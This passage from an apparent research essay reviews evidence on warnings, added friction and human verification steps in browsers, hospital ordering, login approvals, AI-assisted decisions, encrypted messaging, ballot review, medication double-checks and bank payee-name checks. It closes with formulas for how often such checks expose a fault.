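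A few causes accounted for a large share of the errors. On Android, 36% occurred because a site had failed to send an intermediate certificate, which links the site's own certificate to an authority the browser trusts. Other systems fetched the missing certificate automatically. After Google made Chrome on Android do the same, the share fell to 3.0% by August 2017. Chrome still verified the complete chain, so the change removed these false alarms without weakening the check.

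On Windows, a third of the errors came from computers with the wrong date. Chrome couldn't safely ignore these errors, because an attacker might exploit a more lenient rule. Instead, it showed a page explaining that the clock was wrong, with no option to continue. This gave people a task they could complete, instead of the general warning, which left them to judge a threat that didn't exist. In 53% of the reports involving the new page, people corrected the clock before leaving, compared with 3.9% for the general warning. The comparison probably overstates the new page's effect somewhat, because Chrome recognised only some clock errors and these may have been the more obvious ones.

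Chrome first detected wrong clocks by using its own release date, which caught 68% of cases. Asking a Google server for the correct time raised this to 96%. Acer and colleagues expected this and three other changes to replace about a quarter of all certificate warnings.

Removing a quarter of the warnings spares people many interruptions but does less to make the remaining ones credible. If 1 warning in 10,000 was true before the change, and the change removed only false ones, about 1 in 7,500 would be true afterwards. For 1 in 100 to be true, Chrome would have to remove 99% of the false alarms. Acer and colleagues measured how many warnings their changes removed, but not whether people took the remaining ones more seriously.

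## What delays, retyping and other added steps prevent

Friction is a delay or extra step that a designer deliberately adds before an action, such as the "Advanced" link that hid the override in Chrome's certificate warning. The most familiar kind is the "Are you sure?" box. These boxes often fail because clicking "yes" becomes a habitual part of the action they are meant to interrupt.

Norman's idea of a capture slip helps explain why people sometimes give the wrong answer to a confirmation box. In a capture slip, as UXmatters describes it, a person begins one sequence of actions and absent-mindedly switches to a similar one they know better, such as driving halfway to their old workplace on the first day of a new job. Similarly, someone who closes documents all day has a well-practised answer to the confirmation box, and may give it after an hour of editing, when it is wrong.

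According to van Rossum's *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (2005), the interface designer Jef Raskin objected to confirmation boxes because people soon start clicking "OK" without reading, and have second thoughts only after they have confirmed. Raskin's son Aza, also a designer, writes in List Apart's *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo* that people learn to close and click as a single gesture. He doesn't think a louder warning would help, because people would only hurry to get rid of it.

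His remedy is to let people undo the action. Gmail, for instance, deletes a message at once and offers a link to bring it back. Microsoft's *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine* makes a similar case and calls confirmations of reversible actions, such as moving a file to the Recycle Bin, the worst kind. Suppose someone deletes 1,000 files a year, 5 of them by mistake. Two-second confirmations would take 33 minutes a year, even if they caught every mistake, while restoring five files at a minute each would take 5 minutes.

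Undo has limits, some of which readers of Aza Raskin's article pointed out. In a shared document, someone else may have already built on the text a person wants to restore. Email programs can hold a message for a while before sending it, but that delays urgent messages. Undo also depends on someone noticing the error in time, and many approval prompts exist because the action is hard to reverse. A hospital can cancel a drug order, but not after a nurse has given the patient the drug.

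### Checking which patient an order is for

Hospitals provide the strongest field evidence on added steps, because their staff place so many orders that researchers can count even rare errors. A doctor with two patients' records open may deal with an interruption about one and then order a drug in the wrong record. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, which explains changes to US safety guidance, cites a 2013 study that attributed most wrong-patient orders to interruptions.

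To count wrong-patient orders, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, searched hospital records for orders that someone cancelled and then placed for a different patient. The cancellation had to come within 10 minutes and the new order within another 10, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. Of 223 such events, 170 (76%) were wrong-patient orders. The researchers estimated that staff at four hospitals placed 5,246 wrong-patient orders in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders according to Columbia University. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine a year at an average hospital.

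Adelman and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 doctors and other staff who place orders, covering 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm them. Another group had to enter the patient's initials, gender and age before they could reach the order screen. A third group had no added step.

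Compared with the third group, the single click reduced the odds of a wrong-patient event by 16% (95% interval 2% to 28%), and re-entering the details reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). Both steps drew attention to the patient's identity, but people could click without reading. Someone who had opened the wrong record and entered the details of the patient they had in mind would find that they didn't match. But people could also copy the details from the open record without thinking, which may be one reason many errors remained.

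*Intercepting wrong-patient orders in a computerized provider order entry system* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) tested a forced delay in five emergency departments. A box appeared at the start of each ordering session, and staff had to wait 2.5 seconds before they could confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30% at first, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders according to NEJM Journal Watch. They were still 24.8% lower after two years, so the delay kept most of its effect despite repetition. The study wasn't randomised, but the initial fall held up when the researchers used hospital inpatients as a comparison group. The delay appears to have worked better than Adelman and colleagues' single click, although the settings differed.

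Staff looked at the box for 4.2 seconds on average. Green and colleagues calculated that preventing one wrong-patient event took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, or about 1,300 viewings. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the box also prevents errors they didn't count, those that nobody would have noticed in time, which would bring a larger benefit. Their measure, like Adelman and colleagues', includes only errors that the person who placed the order soon noticed and corrected. Preventing one of those saves a little trouble and perhaps some risk.

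Re-entering details takes a little longer than waiting. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that this step added 6.6 seconds per session in Adelman and colleagues' trial. In the emergency department the paper studied, the step added 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 seconds for staff who knew the system better.

Displaying a patient's photograph in the record adds no time to placing an order. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 2,558,746 orders at an emergency department in Boston. There were 133 wrong-patient events per 100,000 orders when the record displayed a photograph and 186 when it didn't, or 28% fewer with a photograph. After adjusting for differences such as how ill the patients were, the researchers found 43% lower odds. The equipment cost less than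 $1,600. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 40% lower odds with photographs in a children's hospital system.

Neither study assigned photographs at random, and a trend in the Boston data suggests the difference between the groups overstates the effect. After the hospital began a campaign to photograph more patients, the share of orders with a photograph rose by about 2.2 percentage points a month. If each photograph had the effect the raw rates suggest, the overall error rate should have fallen by about 1.1 events per 100,000 orders each month, but it fell by only 0.19. Photographs may still be worth having, since they cost so little, but the trial of re-entering details is better evidence of cause and effect.

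Making names easier to tell apart can help too. A newborn intensive care unit replaced temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson" with names based on the mother's first name, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson". Columbia University reports that the odds of a wrong-patient event were 36% lower after the change than before it. Asking staff to confirm the old names would have helped less, because a tired doctor could read "Babygirl J" and feel sure she had the right child.

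### Making people handle the decisive detail

The difference between clicking and re-entering suggests that an added step helps when people can't complete it without the information that would expose the error. If the clerk's software made her retype the new account number from the payment request, she could do it perfectly without learning whose account it was. But if her company sent a code to the supplier's old address, and she had to get it from the supplier before approving the change, she couldn't complete the step by copying from the fraudster's request.

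Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested several ways of drawing people's attention to the decisive detail in a dialog. They asked people recruited online to review games on three websites. The third site, which the researchers secretly ran, displayed what looked like a Windows message asking to install software. It named the publisher as "Microsoft Corporation" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft Corporation" for others. To install the software, people had to move the mouse across the publisher's name in one version and type the name in another. A third version highlighted the name and made people wait five seconds. The simplest version displayed a second pop-up asking them to look at the name.

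| Added step | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" and couldn't identify the name afterwards | Installed from "Microsoft" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 51% | 63% |
| Pop-up asking people to look | 55% | 46% | 68% |
| Swipe across the name | 36% | 26% | 56% |
| Highlight and five-second wait | 31% | 15% | 60% |
| Type the name | 32% | 8% | 60% |

With no added step, people installed the suspicious software about as often as the genuine version. Typing the name nearly halved the suspicious installations and barely changed the genuine ones, so discrimination between the two (d′) rose from almost zero to 0.70. The improvement from swiping alone was not statistically clear. Each figure in the table comes from about 90 people.

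Having to type a detail can make people read it, but it can't make them understand what it means. Of the 31 people who typed the suspicious name and installed the software anyway, 23 could pick out the name afterwards, so they had read it but hadn't treated it as a reason to stop. In pilot tests, people who noticed the odd spelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

Waiting longer didn't help people decide. In a second experiment, a game asked for permission either to store a harmless cookie or to read every file on the computer.

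| Added step | Granted access to all files | Allowed a cookie |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57% |
| Highlight and five-second wait | 27% | 36% |
| Highlight and ten-second wait | 19% | 24% |

Doubling the wait reduced approvals of harmless actions about as much as approvals of dangerous ones, so people seem to have become more reluctant to approve anything. These figures are rough because only about 35 people tested each waiting design. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites research in which well-designed delays helped people tell good AI advice from bad. It also describes a study of pauses in conversations with an AI, in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and were burdened when there was too much. The paper also found that people can prepare their next action when waits are always the same length. That is useful in ordinary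 work, but at an approval prompt people might hover over "approve" until the button starts working.

A dialog that people see only once is an easy test of an added step, because repetition weakens attention. The third experiment, with 872 people, used a dialog they had seen many times. After they had clicked "yes" for about two and a half minutes, a line of text that had not mattered before told them to press "no" and finish early. With no added step, only 14% immediately noticed the change. The share was 15% when bright colours marked the text, 58% when people had to swipe across it and 73% when they had to type it. The first swipe took a median of 37 seconds because people had to learn what to do, but with practice each dialog took less than 5 seconds.

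Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues varied the number of repetitions in a follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (2014). They found that repetition weakened some of the designs that delayed people, but not the two that made them interact with the text. Busse, Fahl and colleagues repeated part of that experiment in *Replication* (2019) and got less encouraging results. The table gives the share of people who followed the new instruction the first time it appeared.

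| | After 1 dialog | After 3 dialogs | After 20 dialogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, no added step | 47% | 40% | 21% |
| 2014, swipe | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| 2019, no added step | 28% | 22% | 15% |
| 2019, swipe | 55% | 44% | 37% |

In 2019, swiping still worked better than no added step, but its benefit shrank with repetition. The drop from 55% to 37% is probably too large to be due to chance. People can learn to swipe across text as automatically as they click "OK". Typing is harder to do automatically because the letters keep changing. The repetition in these experiments lasted only a few minutes, so they can't show how well either step would work over a year.

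In a new experiment with 1,236 people, Busse and colleagues offered some participants a bonus of up to 50 cents for opening messages from a known sender. Those participants lost the whole bonus if they opened a message from an unknown sender. The bonus lowered the share of wrong responses by 12 to 14 percentage points. Most approvers don't lose money when they make a mistake, so a design that works with a bonus may help them less.

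### Typing a name and matching a number

Some software makes people type the name of a file, project or database before deleting it. Aza Raskin discusses an early example, the game *Guild Wars*, in which players had to type a character's name to delete it. He objected that people concentrate on the typing and not on whether they want to delete anything. The habituation experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues gives this objection some support. People in the typing group had to type an instruction to press "no" before they could press "yes", and more than a quarter of them didn't press "no" at once. Some may have wanted to continue, and one participant said the task was fun.

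Typing a name can prevent an error only if the name reveals it. An engineer who means to delete "payroll-test" but has opened "payroll-live" has a good chance of noticing as she types "live". If she has the right database but wrongly believes there is a backup, typing its name won't reveal the mistake. Showing the date of the last backup would be more useful. Typing also takes several seconds, which is acceptable for something people do twice a year. If they had to do it for every file, they would probably start copying the letters without thinking.

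Many companies have employees approve each login on their phones. A criminal who has stolen a password can start one login after another until the employee taps "approve" out of habit or irritation. Number matching makes this harder by requiring the employee to type a number from the login screen into the phone. If the criminal started the login, the number is on the criminal's screen, so the employee doesn't know what to type. With two digits, a guess would be right 1 time in 100.

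With number matching, an absent-minded tap is no longer enough to let someone in. This follows from the design, but how much it reduces accidental approvals in practice is less certain. The typing experiments are only loosely comparable, because participants could always see the text they had to type. Number matching also doesn't stop a criminal who phones the employee, pretends to be from the IT department and reads out the number, or a fake login page that displays the number from the real one. A correct number proves only that the employee has some contact with whoever started the login, who may be someone else.

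### Thinking before seeing the advice

The steps described so far direct people to a detail on the screen. Cognitive forcing instead makes people think about a decision before they accept someone else's answer, for example by having them commit to their own judgement before they see an AI's recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where examples include checklists, pauses to reconsider a diagnosis, and having to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the first.

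*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested such designs on people making decisions with an AI's help. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance on the AI significantly more than explaining its recommendations did, but people liked it less. They tended to trust and prefer the systems they performed worse with. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. An employer who picks an approval screen by asking staff which one they like may therefore end up with the one that prevents the fewest errors.

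The benefit was also uneven, and was greatest for people with a high need for cognition, meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. They may need the help least, since they are more likely to check without a prompt.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. This may be because violence is hard to predict, so thinking longer about a case may not reveal that the AI is wrong, whereas a doctor who pauses over an order can usually remember which patient she meant.

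*AI Watchdog* also cites research in which people saw only part of an AI's solution and had to work out the rest. They accepted fewer wrong answers than when they had no explanation, but they did better still when they saw the complete solution. Withholding part of the solution makes people think, but it can also hide the step where the AI went wrong. In another study the paper cites, people were better at checking an AI's data analysis when the system split the work into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit.

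*AI Watchdog* notes that the evidence for forcing comes from one-off decisions. Writing down her own view of thirty requests a day would be a heavy burden for the clerk, and she might soon write "looks fine" every time. She could do it for just the few requests that change an account, but her view would be useful only if she based it on the contract or a phone call.

### When the step becomes an obstacle

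The more inconvenient a step is, the more actions it stops, including ones that should go ahead. Hospitals have long experience of this with alerts about dangerous drug combinations. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that large numbers of alerts can lead doctors to override important ones along with unimportant ones. The paper covers a system at a hospital in Hokkaido, Japan, where doctors must type a password to override an alert. Typing the password confirms who is overriding the alert but gives the doctor no information about the drugs.

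Alerts can nevertheless improve prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all reported a benefit. But changing what doctors prescribe can also harm patients. In one of the studies, infections after heart surgery rose when a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics.

In a trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues tested a much stronger alert against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Taken together, the drugs can cause serious bleeding. Penn Medicine explains that a soft stop only displays an alert, while a hard stop blocks the order completely. The trial's "nearly hard stop" blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. The researchers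 randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the new alert or to the existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened.

The desired response to an alert was not reordering the drug within 10 minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of alerts with the nearly hard stop and 13.5% under the existing system. The hospital's ethics board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously better that denying it to the other group would be unethical. After six months, the board stopped the trial because four patients in the new-alert group had waited too long for a drug they needed, though none came to harm.

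The trial's measure of success, like adherence to a browser warning, counts wrongful refusals as good decisions. The inconvenient step made it harder to go ahead for every patient, whether or not the combination was justified, and gave the clinician no new information about which patients needed it.

People also find ways around strict limits. US guidance used to recommend that hospitals let staff open only one patient's record at a time, to prevent orders in the wrong one. According to *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, a randomised trial and several other studies found that this did not reduce wrong-patient orders. Some staff used a colleague's login to see a second record, which created a new risk. The updated guidance drops the recommendation and supports using patient photographs.

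A hard block is easier to justify when almost nothing it stops could be legitimate, as with the $444 billion share order at Citigroup, but some patients needed the drug combination. After the trial, ordering both drugs at the two hospitals prompted a call from a pharmacist, who could ask why the patient needed them. About 300 patients a year still received both. Penn Medicine says the combination is sometimes warranted, for instance for patients with HIV, so the number of overrides alone isn't enough to tell whether the pharmacists' calls are working.

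## Which verification steps people complete

An added step prevents errors only if people carry it out as intended. The clerk's company might require a phone call before anyone approves a change to a supplier's account. To stop a fraud, the clerk has to make the call, use a number from an independent source such as the old contract, and refuse the change if the supplier knows nothing about it. Suppose 50% of clerks make the call, 60% of those use the number from the old contract, and 90% of those refuse when the supplier denies requesting the change. The rule then stops only 27% of frauds, although the call log shows 50% compliance.

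Studies of verification often measure only one of three rates: how many people start a check, how many complete it properly, or how many act on a mismatch. One of these rates can be high even when another is very low.

### Comparing keys and account numbers

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the recipient's device can read it. The sender's app needs the recipient's public key, a long number that it normally gets from the app company's server. An attacker who controls the server could send a different key, read the messages and pass them on. The sender and recipient can detect this by comparing a fingerprint, a shorter code that their apps calculate from the keys. If the codes differ, someone may be intercepting their messages.

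The apps accept the first key they receive and leave users to find the code and compare it. *Sounds Good?* (2024), a paper on exchanging contact details securely in groups, cites half a dozen studies finding that people almost never do this. It adds that most users don't know the default is less secure than they expect.

Many people who try to verify a contact also fail. In a test of Signal with 28 computer science students, 21 could not verify the other person's key. Researchers found similar problems with WhatsApp, Viber and Telegram, whose users didn't know they needed to compare codes and couldn't do it without extra instructions.

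Other experiments skip these obstacles and test only the comparison. For *On the Pitfalls of End-to-End Encrypted Communications* (2017), researchers gave people a phone, warned them about accepting incorrect codes and had them compare several codes. This kind of experiment can show how well people spot a mismatch when they are looking for one, but not how often they would look.

The format of the code affects how well people compare it. Dechand, Schürmann and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study of Textual Key-Fingerprint Representations*, compared six text formats with 1,047 people. People detected more attacks with codes made of words than with traditional hexadecimal codes (the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f), and found the words easier to use. Tan, Bauer and colleagues (2017), in *Can Unicorns Help Users Compare Crypto Key Fingerprints?*, tested eight formats, including pictures,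 and found that the pictures varied in how well they worked. They point out that an attacker can choose a key whose fingerprint closely resembles the real one, to fool people who compare only part of it.

A longer code is harder to forge in full, but people compare it less reliably. *The Effect of Length on Key Fingerprint Verification Security and Usability* found that errors that compromise security rose significantly with length, especially for the longest codes, while harmless errors stayed rare. People took more time to compare longer codes only when the two codes were very similar. The paper concludes that the codes in Signal and WhatsApp provide considerably less security than people usually assume.

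This is also the closest evidence on cryptocurrency addresses, which people have to compare in much the same way. An address on the Ethereum network has 40 hexadecimal characters. Someone who checks only the first four and last four is relying on 8 characters, which have 16⁸ (about 4.3 billion) possible combinations. A computer generating a million addresses a second would take a little over an hour, on average, to find one that matched all eight. Matching all 40 would be practically impossible, but few people would read all 40 before every payment.

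Reading an address or account number correctly doesn't help if the person compares it with the wrong source, such as a fraudster's email. Software can remove most of the work by saving the details after one careful check and letting people choose them by name from then on, so that they need to verify only new or changed details.

### Reviewing a printed ballot

Ballots are easier to check than keys because voters know whom they meant to choose. In parts of the United States, voters make their choices on a touch screen, and a ballot-marking device prints them on paper. Voters can read the printout before scanning it. If malicious software prints the wrong name, a recount will include the wrong vote, so only the voter can catch the error.

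For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up a mock polling place in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They told 241 people they were testing a new type of voting machine. Each person voted in 13 races from the city's 2018 ballot, and the machine changed one race on every printout. An observer noted who looked at the printed ballot for at least two seconds.

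| What voters received | People | Examined the ballot | Told a poll worker about an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| A spoken reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| Before scanning, a statement that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| Before scanning, a question about whether they had reviewed every selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
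| A written list of candidates to vote for, and the statement | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A written list of candidates to vote for, and the question | 21 | 95% | 86% |

The statement about the official record made people far more likely to examine their ballots, but those who did were no more likely to report an error. Without a reminder, 36 people examined their ballots and 6 reported an error, or 1 in 6. With the statement, 23 examined their ballots and 4 reported an error, again about 1 in 6. With the list and the question, 20 examined their ballots and 18 reported an error. These comparisons assume that everyone who reported an error had examined the ballot. The list seems to have helped by giving people something to compare with the printout.

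Of the 34 people who received a list, 8 didn't follow it, often because they preferred their own party. Only one of those 8 noticed the change, compared with 73% of those who voted exactly as the list directed. The list no longer matched the choices of people who departed from it. However, the candidates on the list were chosen at random, and people may have checked more carefully than usual because they had been told to vote for strangers. A list of their own choices might help less. The groups were also small, and only the final row shows a rise in reporting that chance can't easily explain.

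Voters in a real election behaved much like those who got no reminder. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* describes a polling place where DeMillo, Kadel and Marks observed that half the voters didn't inspect their printed ballots. The other half looked at theirs for an average of 3.9 seconds, or about a fifth of a second for each of the 18 contests.

People can do much better when they have to check. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum and colleagues (2022) altered votes and then required participants to compare their ballots with the list they had voted from. Participants made only 4 errors in 1,440 contests, and the length of the ballot made no difference. *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question* (Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore, 2020) had earlier reported that voters mostly can verify their ballots but mostly don't. The near-perfect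 result in the 2022 study depended on people knowing that they were looking for changes and having the right answers in front of them, advantages that voters at an ordinary polling place usually lack.

### Double-checking medication

Hospitals often require a second nurse to check high-risk drugs before the first nurse gives them to a patient. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the order without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse says something like "That's five milligrams, isn't it?" and the second agrees.

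If two nurses each miss 10% of errors and check independently, together they will miss only 1%. If the second nurse accepts what the first one says, the pair will still miss about 10%. This can also happen outside hospitals. The three people who handled Citibank's Revlon payment shared one mistaken belief about it.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, a systematic review, reports that nurses often double-check inconsistently, and notes that a record of a completed check doesn't show that anyone checked independently. Nurses skip checks because of frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse or a belief that the risk is low.

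In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff gave opioids in a simulated room with 8 planted hazards. They identified or avoided a median of 6 hazards, but completed a median of only 1 of the 7 items in the double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any of the other items.

People can check the right item and still miss the error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* counted 29 errors that nurses could have stopped when they double-checked the drug, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step but didn't recognise the error. In the other 15, the check apparently never covered that step. People have the least time to recalculate a dose in emergencies like these, so routine checks may well catch more.

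Double-checking seems to have a modest benefit in ordinary care. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking, a 29% reduction. At that rate, double-checking prevents one error for about every 1,160 medications, which would take 19 hours of nursing time if the second nurse spent one minute on each. The study's researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically, but the 19 hours could be worthwhile if the error would have been fatal.

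The evidence doesn't settle whether double-checking works. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found too little evidence that double-checking lowers error rates. Most studies in that review hadn't defined independent checking or measured how often nurses did it. The lack of evidence could therefore mean that a second check adds little, or that few nurses checked independently. A hospital would need to know which before deciding whether to drop its double-checking rule or enforce it.

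### Letting the bank compare the names

Payee-name checks avoid many of these problems because software compares the names. Kirchmann's *Verification of Payee* describes the process that eurozone banks have had to follow since 9 October 2025. The payer enters a name and an account number, and the payer's bank sends both to the bank that holds the account. That bank compares the name with its records and returns the result before the payer authorises the transfer.

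According to Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025*, the result of the payee check can be a match, a close match, no match or a message that verification isn't possible. For a close match, the payer also sees the name on the account. The payer can continue whatever the result, but the payer's bank isn't responsible if the result was a close match or no match and the money goes to the wrong person.

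This would help the clerk with the question her screen left open. The evidence comes from the bank that holds the account, not from whoever wrote the request, and she doesn't have to find an old contract or read a long number. It wouldn't stop a fraud if the criminal's account name was close enough to the supplier's to pass, or if someone had been persuaded to pay a criminal under the criminal's real name.

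The reported benefits of name checks vary widely. RegTech Analyst's *Verification of Payee*, which relays the views of the software company Tietoevry Banking, reports that the Netherlands cut all fraud by 81% and misdirected payments by 67%. BriefGlance's *ION Treasury Goes Live With EU's Mandatory Payee Verification Rule* (2026) reports a 17% fall in the UK in authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending money themselves. All three figures come from the marketing of companies that sell payment software. The Dutch fraud figure is surprisingly high for a check that can't detect a scam when the names match. Banks often introduce several anti-fraud measures at once, so a fall in fraud may not be due to the name check alone.

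Early EU results show how often the names fail to match. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports that 80% of 180 million French transactions in the first month produced a match or partial match, leaving about 36 million with some other result. Convera, a payments company, reports match rates above 92% for its European payments. In NoCash, a manager at SurePay, which sells these checks, puts the rate at about 44% for basic systems and above 80% in its most mature markets. He blames the gap on poor data, matching rules and oversight.

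Very few of the mismatches can be frauds, and customers have noticed. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Empfängerüberprüfung beim Banking* (October 2026) reports a representative German survey taken after a year of the checks. Of people warned in the previous six months, 58% said they got a warning on about a quarter or more of their transfers. A missing middle name or a misplaced hyphen can trigger one. Some people said they now ignored the warnings, while others had caught an outdated account number or an error in a photographed invoice. Although 91% of online banking users approved of the idea of the checks, 27% thought banks had implemented them badly.

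Suppose that 1 transfer in 10,000 is a fraud that triggers a warning. If a customer gets a warning on every fourth transfer, about 1 warning in 2,500 is true. If better matching reduced warnings to 1 transfer in 100 without missing any frauds, 1 warning in 100 would be true. Germany's federation of consumer organisations wants banks to improve matching by recognising a payee whose first and last names are swapped or whose middle name is missing.

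Most payers probably continue after a mismatch, but the exact share is unclear. Convera says its customers keep booking payments whether or not the name matches. Natixis CIB found that the checks had little effect on the number of transfers in France. If half of the payers who got no match or a partial match had given up, transfers would have fallen by about 10%, which the banks would surely have noticed. But some payers may have corrected the name and tried again, or phoned the payee before continuing. Continuing after a careful phone call is a good decision, so even an exact figure wouldn't show how many approvals were unsafe.

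### What completed checks have in common

The table shows the three rates. For ballots, each percentage is a share of everyone in the group. The other rows combine studies that measured different things, so their figures are only roughly comparable.

| Task | Who starts the check | Who completes it properly | Who acts on a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing keys in a messaging app | Almost nobody | 7 of 28 students who were asked to | No reliable figure |
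| Reading a long address | No reliable figure | Fewer people as the address gets longer | No reliable figure |
| Reviewing a ballot without a reminder | 40% | 7.8% identified the error in a survey | 6.6% told a poll worker |
| Reviewing a ballot with a list and a spoken question | 95% | 71% identified the error in a survey | 86% told a poll worker |
| Double-checking medication in simulations | 48% checked the dose | A median of 1 item out of 7 | Nurses stopped none of 29 errors |
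| Bank payee-name check | Automatic for each transfer | The bank's software | Probably a minority stop |

Among people given the list and asked the question, more told a poll worker about a problem than could correctly identify it in the survey afterwards. People can notice an error on a ballot and then forget which race it affected.

People mostly completed a check when they had the right answer to compare against. Voters with a list could go down it line by line, while others had to remember 13 choices. A simple rule, such as choosing one party throughout, can also serve as a reference. Of the 15 voters who had followed that rule and caught the error, 9 had received a candidate from another party, and 6 of those 9 said they noticed the error because of the party. The nurses in the resuscitation study had to work out the right answer themselves, and often agreed with a wrong one.

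The timing of the reminder also seems to matter. The spoken reminder at check-in, before people had a ballot to review, had no clear effect. The sign was in the right place, but 11 of the 30 people never noticed it. The more promising reminders came from a person who spoke to voters after their ballots printed and before they scanned them. For the clerk, a message when she opens a request to change an account would probably help more than a training session in January.

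People also need to know why a check matters. One voter, asked about reviewing the paper, replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." Others thought the machine had already recorded their vote and the paper was just a receipt. Users of messaging apps likewise see no reason to compare codes if they believe the app already protects them.

Finally, someone who finds a mismatch has to trust that it isn't their own mistake and know what to do next. In the ballot experiment, 5 of the 44 people who reported a change in the survey thought they might have caused it themselves. Three participants worried that they wouldn't know what to do about a wrong ballot in a real election. A bank customer who sees "no match" may also not know what to do if the screen offers only "continue" and "cancel", with no way to call the payee on a saved number.

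Checking takes time. People who noticed the error averaged 121 seconds between printing and scanning their ballots, compared with 43 for the rest. Bernhard and colleagues recommend giving voters a separate place to review their ballots, so that careful people don't hold up the queue. A clerk with thirty requests waiting likewise needs time set aside for calls.

### How a few checks can protect many people

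A check that most people skip can still expose a fault that affects many of them. Let v be the share of people who check and d the chance that a check reveals the fault. Each altered item then has a probability vd of being caught and 1 − vd of slipping through. If the checks are independent, all n items slip through with probability (1 − vd)ⁿ, so the probability that someone catches at least one is

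1 − (1 − vd)ⁿ

If 10% of people check and each check catches an alteration half the time, a single altered payment has only a 5% chance of being caught (vd = 0.05). Among 50 altered items, the chance that someone catches at least one is 92%.

Key comparison can be useful even though almost nobody does it, because a company that secretly replaced the keys of a million users would probably be caught by the few who compare them. If the company replaced only one dissident's key, other users' checks would not protect that person. Similarly, a few careful users would probably catch a faulty update that made an AI agent propose the same harmful action to thousands of people, but their checks would not help someone whose agent misread that person's own instructions.

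The formula holds only if one discovery is enough to expose the fault, and often it isn't. If officials ignored the problem until they had five reports, the probability for the 50 items would fall from 92% to about 10%. They might have good reason to wait, since some people report their own mistakes as faults.

Elections show how much this matters. Changing a vote from one candidate to another moves the margin by two votes, so an attacker has to alter at least half as many votes as the margin. Voters who catch and correct a change force the attacker to alter more. If m is the margin as a share of all votes and c is the share of altered ballots that voters catch and report, Bernhard and colleagues calculate that the share of all voters who report a problem will be at least

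m × c / (2(1 − c))

At a polling place with 1,000 voters and a 1% margin, an attacker has to get 5 altered votes past the voters. If voters catch 20% of the changes, the attacker has to alter 6.25 ballots on average, and 1.25 voters complain. If they catch 80%, the attacker has to alter 25 ballots, and 20 voters complain. Better checking produces more evidence because voters catch a larger share of the changes and the attacker has to make more of them.

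With a margin of 0.5%, only about 18 voters in 100,000 would complain at the 6.6% rate of voters who had no reminder. Someone would almost certainly notice the fraud, but officials could easily mistake 18 complaints for ordinary confusion. At the 86% rate of the most successful group, about 1,500 would complain. If officials required reports from 1% of voters before taking a drastic step such as rerunning the election, voters would have to catch more than 80% of the changes. They would have to catch more than 29% to trigger an investigation at 0.1%. These estimates are optimistic, because an attacker could target voters who seem less likely to check, such as those who leave some races blank.

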